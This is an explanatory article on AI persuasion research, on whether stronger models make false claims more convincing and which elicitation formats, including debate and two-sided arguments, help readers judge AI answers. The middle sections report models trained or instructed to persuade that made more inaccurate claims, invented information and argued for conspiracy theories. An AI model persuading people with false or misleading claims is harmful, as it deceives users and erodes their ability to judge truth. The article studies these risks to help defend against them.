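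Most readers see both a forecast's probability and the reasons given for it, but the two don't have the same track record. In its standard instructions, Metaculus asks its own bots to describe one scenario in which the answer is no and another in which it is yes, and then to give a probability. The tournament scores only the probability. If a bot with a good record gives a merger a 30% chance of failing and describes a regulator blocking it in May, a reader has good reason to accept the 30%, but the record is no evidence that a regulator would be the cause or that the merger would fail in May.

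## Whether more capable models make weak claims more persuasive

Newer models forecast better than older ones, and they probably argue better too. That is welcome if they mainly persuade people of claims that deserve belief, but it's a problem if they also make weak claims, meaning false or poorly supported ones, easier to believe. We therefore need to know whether more capable models are more persuasive, and whether their weak claims become more convincing by as much as their sound ones.

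A study can answer the first question without answering the second. Each figure in the invented table below is the average rise in readers' credence in a claim after a model argues for it.

| Model | Sound claims | Weak claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Newer model A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Newer model B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

Models A and B are equally persuasive on average, and both are more persuasive than the older model. But A's gains are almost entirely on sound claims, while B's are larger on weak ones, so measuring only the average would not reveal the difference.

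### Size, training and instructions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about politics. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 stances. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

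Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and each tenfold increase moved opinions by a further 1.59 points. That gain is modest, since the leading models of the time already moved opinions by about 10.6 points. It also came mostly from open models to which the researchers had given identical chat training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so size did not reliably predict how persuasive those models were.

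The later stages of training mattered more than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 points to the open models' usual 7.3. The method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained heavily.

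Some instructions also made the model more persuasive. The researchers tried eight, including instructions to tell stories and to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The appeal to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

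These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also differ in persuasiveness, and size alone seems unlikely to explain why. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

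### Claim density

The instruction to provide evidence was most persuasive when it led a model to make more fact-checkable claims. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, the number of claims per conversation had an average correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The correlation's 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because it was estimated from only eight instructions. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues assigned at random, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

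A correlation like this can't show that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because an instruction that adds claims may also change the tone or the quality of the arguments. Later experiments came closer to testing this by slowing the AI down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. The strongest humans were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for doing well, but the AI was still more persuasive.

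The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. They practiced against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had originally written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

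Participants' ratings fit the idea that the lost information mattered. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

But the limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a short reply has more time to think of objections than someone who instantly gets 300 words. The number of claims also seems to be only part of the explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

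Hackenburg and colleagues also report that claim density explained 89% of the differences in average persuasion between conditions. But there were only 13 conditions, and they also differed in who was writing and how much they wrote. In a separate analysis that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

*Just the Facts* (2026) provides better evidence that length is not the main cause. In it, an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to be as brief as possible while still persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies, but the shorter replies very probably kept at least half of the usual effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply. That instruction removed facts and arguments together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

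In another version, closer to how people normally use chatbots, the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as when the AI was told to persuade. The details a chatbot gives can therefore change what people believe even when it isn't acting as an advocate.

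### More claims and more false ones

The 2025 experiments also showed that models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI that could search the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84). 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The table shows how three changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

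| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 points | +4.9 points |

The instruction to provide evidence similarly lowered accuracy. The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% without the instruction to 62% with it. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

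Among the open models with identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from pushing a model to persuade, or from something in how companies train their models, rather than from capability itself.

A less accurate model can still tell people more true things if it makes more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with an average of about 5 and 1.

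The falsehoods may therefore have been a side effect of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one large open model to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to provide evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were also no more persuasive.

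False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' ratings of whether the other side had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, so participants could barely tell which persuaders were less accurate.

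This is poor discrimination, but it doesn't show how much undeserved credence resulted. Participants rated their agreement with policies, and whether to raise a tax depends on values as well as facts, so there is no correct answer by which someone who moved from 40 to 54 should have stopped at 47. Some of the movement may have been reasonable, since participants heard many true things that were new to them. They should have discounted those facts somewhat, because the model had instructions to argue for one side and could probably have found a long list for the other. The studies don't measure how much they should have discounted them.

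### Arguing for false theories

With conspiracy theories, researchers can better tell which side of an argument is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers checked the theories from the first three experiments and found that about nine in ten were false, so the AI was usually defending a weak claim when it argued for a theory and a sound one when it argued against.

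| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. The three newer models were better at both. On average, they raised belief by 20.1 points when promoting the theories and lowered it by 20.3 when debunking them, 8.2 and 7.4 points more than GPT-4o. Taken at face value, these results show that better models made weak claims more persuasive by about as much as sound ones.

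That comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4o and the newer models were in different experiments, with separately recruited participants and some changes to the procedure. The researchers describe the results for the newer models as broadly similar to those for GPT-4o. The newer models also differed from one another, since Claude did better with the weak side and Gemini with the sound one.

Claude raised belief in the theories more than Gemini did, even though Claude made false claims 40.7% of the time when arguing for them and Gemini did so 88.6% of the time. Still, arguing persuasively for a false theory may require some false claims. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still debunked the theories about as well, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them.

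Part of that drop occurred because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it should have, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, mostly by arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Accuracy mattered more here than in the political experiments, probably because there is plenty of real evidence for each side of a policy debate but little for a false theory.

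Truth had some other advantages. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, but only 7% moved that far when it argued for it. After the AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

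Jones and colleagues also found little advantage for truth in their experiments with reasoning questions. Their chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer only if participants had already been very confident in their own answers. These results suggest that arguing for the right answer doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive to people who are unsure, who are the most likely to ask one.

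A model may also be able to argue persuasively for a weak claim but decline to do so. GPT-5.2 was in the same experiment as the three newer models in the table and received the same instructions. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that rarely argues for false theories. But a model can only refuse in this way if it recognizes that a claim is false, so this gives no protection when the model is mistaken or when nobody yet knows the answer, as with most forecasts.

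### Lasting effects and everyday use

Most of the change in opinion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect therefore lasted at least as well as the humans'.

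Changing a person's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. In their own charity experiment, the AI used a different strategy, describing what individual donations achieve. It persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

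The effects can also be far smaller when persuasion happens during ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

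Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument. Hiding the AI's intentions probably didn't weaken the effect, since *Just the Facts* found that telling participants about them made no detectable difference. A likelier reason is that economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

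That is less reassuring about detailed answers that people have asked for than about hidden campaigns. A user who asks a chatbot how a trade dispute will end has chosen the subject and will probably read the answer. In that respect the user is more like the people in the open conversation, although the answer may not be meant to persuade anyone.

### An experiment on weak and sound claims

These studies largely answer the first question. More capable models tend to persuade people more, although a model's later training and instructions can matter more than its size. The second question remains open because the political experiments measured agreement rather than belief in factual claims, and the research on conspiracy theories tested old and new models only in separate experiments.

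A direct test would have different models argue for the same claims. Researchers could choose 60 factual claims that most people are unsure about, such as whether a certain drug shortens a common illness. They would select them using a specialist panel's estimates of how likely each claim is given the evidence, so that 30 have a probability of about 0.8 and 30 have a probability of about 0.2. They would randomly assign each participant one claim and one of several models, which would argue that the claim is true. Participants would estimate the probability that the claim is true before and after seeing the model's argument.

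The models should differ in capability but come from the same developer and have had similar training, because the two versions of GPT-4o show how much training alone can change persuasion. If W is the average rise in credence for weak claims and S the average rise for sound ones, the result of interest is

$$D = (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}) - (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})$$

A positive D means weak claims gained more from the better model. In the invented table, D is −0.09 for model A and +0.03 for model B.

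For half of the participants, every model would make exactly ten checkable claims in 300 words, and the text would appear at the same speed. If the newer model's advantage on weak claims disappeared, it would have come from the quantity or speed of the argument. If the advantage remained, the newer model would be choosing or arranging its points more convincingly. The researchers would also need to record how often each model refused to argue for a weak claim, because a persuasive model that often refuses could otherwise look the same as an unpersuasive one that always complies.

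Readers could still be misled even if D were zero. Participants who start at 0.5 on a claim that deserves 0.2 already believe it too much, so any rise in W adds to their undeserved belief, no matter how much their belief in sound claims also rises.

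## Which formats for questions and answers correct the effect

If a model can make weak claims convincing, readers need more protection than their own ability to spot those claims. One option is to change the *elicitation format*, the form in which someone asks for a judgment or presents an answer. For example, a user might ask for a separate probability for each step of a story, or a developer might make a chatbot argue both for and against its own answer.

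A format can make readers warier without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced people's overreliance on a model but did not make their reliance more appropriate. Questions about Linda or about the future usually have no known correct answer, so psychologists have used weaker tests, which check whether people's estimates are consistent or whether a format undoes a shift in belief that an earlier task caused.

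### The plain claim beside the detailed one

A chatbot that predicts a bus strike in May over pensions could also estimate the probability of any bus strike this year. Readers could then see that the first event is one case of the second.

In the Linda problem, 85% of people picked the longer statement as more likely even though they saw both. Expertise did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists in the Boston area to rank patients' symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but not partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Nearly all of them said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too, so they had not misread the question.

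People did much better when the added detail only made a number stricter. In another problem, 96 students ranked predictions about a runner whose best mile that season was 4:06. Nobody ranked "under 4 minutes" above "under 4:06". But 76% ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under 4 minutes" above at least one of its two parts. A fast second half helps to explain a fast mile, and that link seems to have kept students from noticing that the combined prediction can't be more likely than either part.

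Putting the two claims side by side may therefore protect readers from an overly exact date or price better than from an invented cause. That inference is based on a few problems, none of which used AI forecasts.

### Counting cases

Changing the wording of a question can correct the effect more than showing both claims does. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were also over 55. The second number can't be higher than the first.

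| How the question asked for estimates | Students who gave the narrower group the higher number |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, with a separate question about men over 55 first | 31% |
| As counts out of 100 men | 25% |
| As counts, with a separate question about men over 55 first | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think asking for counts helps because people picture individuals and see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the main reason is that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning, while "probability" has several. To test this, they removed the cues that were supposed to help people picture a group. When the Linda problem described just one woman and left out the number 200, but still asked "how many", only 16% of people broke the conjunction rule.

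The health survey doesn't fit their explanation well, because "percentage" is also a mathematical word, yet 65% of the students who gave percentages made the error. Both explanations may be partly right. Asking for a count seems safer than asking for a percentage.

The benefit of frequency wording varies a lot. Hertwig and Gigerenzer review an experiment by Fiedler in which it cut the error rate from 73% to 23%, and one by Jones and colleagues in which the rate fell only from 85% to 81%. They note that it isn't clear whether Jones and colleagues asked for counts or percentages.

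Counts also don't help much if people see only the detailed version, as the experiments on words in a novel showed. A user should therefore ask about both events, starting with the broader one: "Of 100 cities in this position, how many will have a bus strike this year? In how many of those will the strike be about pensions?" If the second answer is larger than the first, the mistake is obvious.

The user also has to decide which cities are "in this position". Strikes might be far more common in cities with the same union than in cities of the same size, and counting doesn't show which comparison is better.

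### One step at a time

The second row of the health survey table shows a mild form of step-by-step estimation. Students who first thought about how many men were over 55 made less than half as many errors. A fuller version gives each step in a story its own probability and multiplies them. This shows how much each added condition lowers the total probability, but the final number can be much too low.

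Imagine that a city plans a tram line. The council has to approve the route, a contractor has to sign, the tracks have to pass inspection, and the first tram has to run by 2030. A national grant is as likely as not. With the grant, each step has a probability of 0.9, and without it 0.3, regardless of the other steps. Someone who judges the steps separately will give each one 0.6, the average of the two, and conclude that the tram has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The correct figure is

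$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.33$$

The steps share a cause, so each success is a sign that the city got the grant. The four steps have probabilities of 0.60, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Someone who uses 0.6 for all four underestimates the tram's chances by more than half.

Yudkowsky's warning about extreme probabilities applies here too, since people may hesitate to write down 0.88. An entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, notes that the market odds on Donald Trump's nomination implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, such numbers might have sounded overconfident. The entry adds that multiplying many probabilities together may especially persuade readers who know about the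 conjunction fallacy. They expect a detailed story to be improbable, so a tiny result looks right to them.

The opposite mistake is to list many separate routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slightly overestimating the probability of each route makes the total very large. If six routes can't happen together and each has a probability of 0.05, the outcome has a probability of 0.30. A forecaster who gives each route 0.10 will say 0.60. The post adds that people seldom do this sum openly. More often, they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the reader to overestimate the total.

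So the number of steps or routes listed can raise or lower an estimate. A user can guard against this by also estimating the outcome directly and looking for the reason if the two estimates differ widely.

### The alternatives in full

A forecast often describes one outcome at length and covers all the others with "otherwise". Support theory predicts that this inflates the judged probability of the outcome described at length, and that describing the others just as fully should reverse the effect. In the invented merger case, a list of ways the deal could fail raised the support for failure from 4 to 6 and its judged probability from 0.4 to 0.5. If the chatbot also listed ways the deal could go through, and this raised the support for success from 6 to 9, the judged probability of failure would return to 6/15, or 0.4.

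Outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways need this treatment most. Tversky and Kahneman note that when people judge by scenarios, they rate an outcome with one chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more probable than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes, such as the plan's failure. They can imagine the success as a single plausible story, but they leave out the causes of failure because each one seems too unlikely to mention.

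The format can have a strong effect. Naming three more diagnoses roughly halved the probability that the junior doctors gave to gastroenteritis. But there was no correct probability to compare with either figure, so the longer list may have corrected an overestimate or created an underestimate. Naming poor examples can also make a category seem less likely than naming none. Two lists of equal length can therefore still be unbalanced, for example if a chatbot gives five vivid paths to war and five weak paths to peace.

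Asking readers to divide exactly 100% among the named outcomes keeps the total consistent but doesn't remove the distortion. For example, the rescaled probabilities of Tetlock's experts still differed from their original ones.

### Explaining another outcome

People who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining a second outcome removes this effect. In one of their three experiments, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on seven teams early in the 1993 season. Some then wrote down why the Montreal Expos might win their division. Others wrote down the same thing and then why a different team might win. Everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would finish first.

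| What people explained | Average probability for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs, both reasonable contenders, removed most or all of the increase, but explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that fans expected to finish last, barely reduced it. A chatbot that mentions only a far-fetched alternative may therefore leave a reader about as confident in its main story as before.

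The second explanation can correct the effect even when it supports the same conclusion as the first. In an experiment about a fictional football game, people who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team rated its chances about the same as people who had explained nothing. But the facts they remembered still favored that team more than those the other group remembered. Hirt and Markman think that when people find a second believable story, they realize the result is hard to predict and then consider further possibilities on their own.

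In the remaining experiment, this correction only brought people back to what they would have believed anyway. They read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and estimated the correlation between taking risks and success in the job. People who explained why risk-taking might help put the correlation at 0.65 on average, and people who explained why it might hurt put it at −0.17. Those who explained two different relationships gave averages between 0.26 and 0.33, almost the same as the 0.32 from people who had explained nothing. The case histories favored neither side, so any good reasons for expecting a positive correlation must have come from elsewhere.

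*Reasons for Confidence* describes a more demanding exercise. Before answering each general-knowledge question, people wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each of two answers. They also rated the strength of each reason. Hirt and Markman list this among the experiments in which such exercises reduced overconfidence.

When people use a chatbot, the chatbot does the writing. They can ask it to explain why its forecast might be wrong, but reading a counterargument may not work as well as having to think of one.

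### Arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested ready-made counterarguments on high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgment.

The participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the long working text it writes before answering, and the third saw a summary of that text. The fourth read an explanation of why the answer was right. The fifth read up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

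| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Showing people arguments on both sides reduced their acceptance of wrong answers and increased their acceptance of right ones, each by about 7 points. Overall acceptance was 57.3%, the same as with the answer alone, so the format did not make people more suspicious of answers in general.

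The paper's figures for precision and recall give a second estimate of how many wrong answers people accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong,

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, which gives 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for reasoning traces, 58% for arguments in favor and 47% for arguments on both sides. All four results are within about a point of the figures in the table, and the formats rank in nearly the same order.

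Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their results reasoning traces led to the same share of correct verdicts, 60.4%. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers also report that explanations and traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, and it fell to 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments.

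Whether traces or two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the model is right. If 90 of 100 answers were right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, traces would lead to about 72 correct verdicts and two-sided arguments to about 66. If only 10 were right, the figures would be about 49 and 55. Two-sided arguments are more useful when errors are common or serious.

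Traces may have helped because they are untidy. Participants said 43.5% of the traces did not help them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. Confused working may be a sign of a wrong answer, and a polished explanation may hide that confusion. The summaries, which resemble what leading companies show their users, led to fewer correct verdicts than the full traces.

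Two-sided arguments may work similarly, by letting readers compare a strong case with a weak one. In one of the paper's examples, the model had solved an integral correctly. The case for the answer goes through the solution, while the case against mostly lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong. A reader who can't do the calculation may still notice that the case against includes no specific error in the solution.

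Showing arguments on both sides may lead people who already know the subject to judge answers less accurately. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, 80.0% of verdicts were correct when they saw the answer alone and 61.5% when they saw arguments on both sides. But these subgroups were small. Even the full groups gave only about 100 verdicts each on wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points between two of them could easily be due to chance.

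### Debate

In a debate, each side can also answer the other. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that a good opponent will expose a false claim that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not improve people's answers to questions about long texts. Later experiments found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

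In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues used claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, either the true one or the false one. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

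| Judge and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in people's scores, while the single adviser produced none. That is encouraging, because an adviser who argues for one answer resembles a chatbot that defends its own. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so the two groups' final scores are closer than the changes suggest. A score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

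After people read a debate, the more confident verdicts were somewhat more likely to be correct. Overall, 61.3% of individual verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy.

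Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma-3-4B got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be chance. Most of the stronger models answered correctly in more than 80% of cases without the debate, so it had few errors to correct and the side arguing for the false answer had many chances to mislead them. On these questions, a reader would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 directly than to read the debate.

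That wouldn't help with questions that no model can yet answer, such as what will happen in 2030. It's also unclear whether debate would help. In these experiments one debater was defending the correct answer, but two debaters arguing about the next decade can both be plausible and wrong. Still, in a debate each outcome has an advocate who gets the same number of words, so neither outcome can look more likely just because it is the only one described in detail.

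### The formats compared

The table below also includes formats from other experiments, such as links to sources, wording that matches the model's confidence, and limits on length and speed. The last column shows whether these experiments used AI outputs.

| Format | Kind of detail | Tested effect | Cost or risk | AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim beside the detailed one | Narrowing | Little help in the Linda problem; no errors with a tighter number | Almost none | No |
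| Counts of cases | Narrowing | Errors fell from 65% to 25% in the health survey | The user must choose a comparison group | No |
| Separate estimate for each step | Narrowing | A separate question about age cut errors from 65% to 31% | Too low if steps share a cause or the list omits other routes | No |
| Alternatives in full | Narrowing | Lowered the probability of the main diagnosis; effect on accuracy unknown | Weak examples can distort the result | No |
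| Explaining another outcome | Causal stories | Removed most or all of the boost from explaining one outcome | Takes effort; fails if the alternative is far-fetched | No |
| Consistency checks and scoring | Narrowing | Expose contradictions and poor track records | Many questions; scores must wait for outcomes | Yes |
| Links to sources | Supporting | People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones | Most people don't click | Yes |
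| Arguments on both sides | Supporting | People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, in small groups | More to read; may confuse people who know the answer | Yes |
| Debate | Supporting | Raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%; mixed for AI judges | About 600 words per question | Yes |
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | Tone | Better discrimination, in a simulation | Useless if the model's confidence is a poor guide | Yes |
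| Limits on length and speed | Claim density | Removed the AI's persuasive lead over coached debaters; discrimination untested | Readers lose true information too | Yes |
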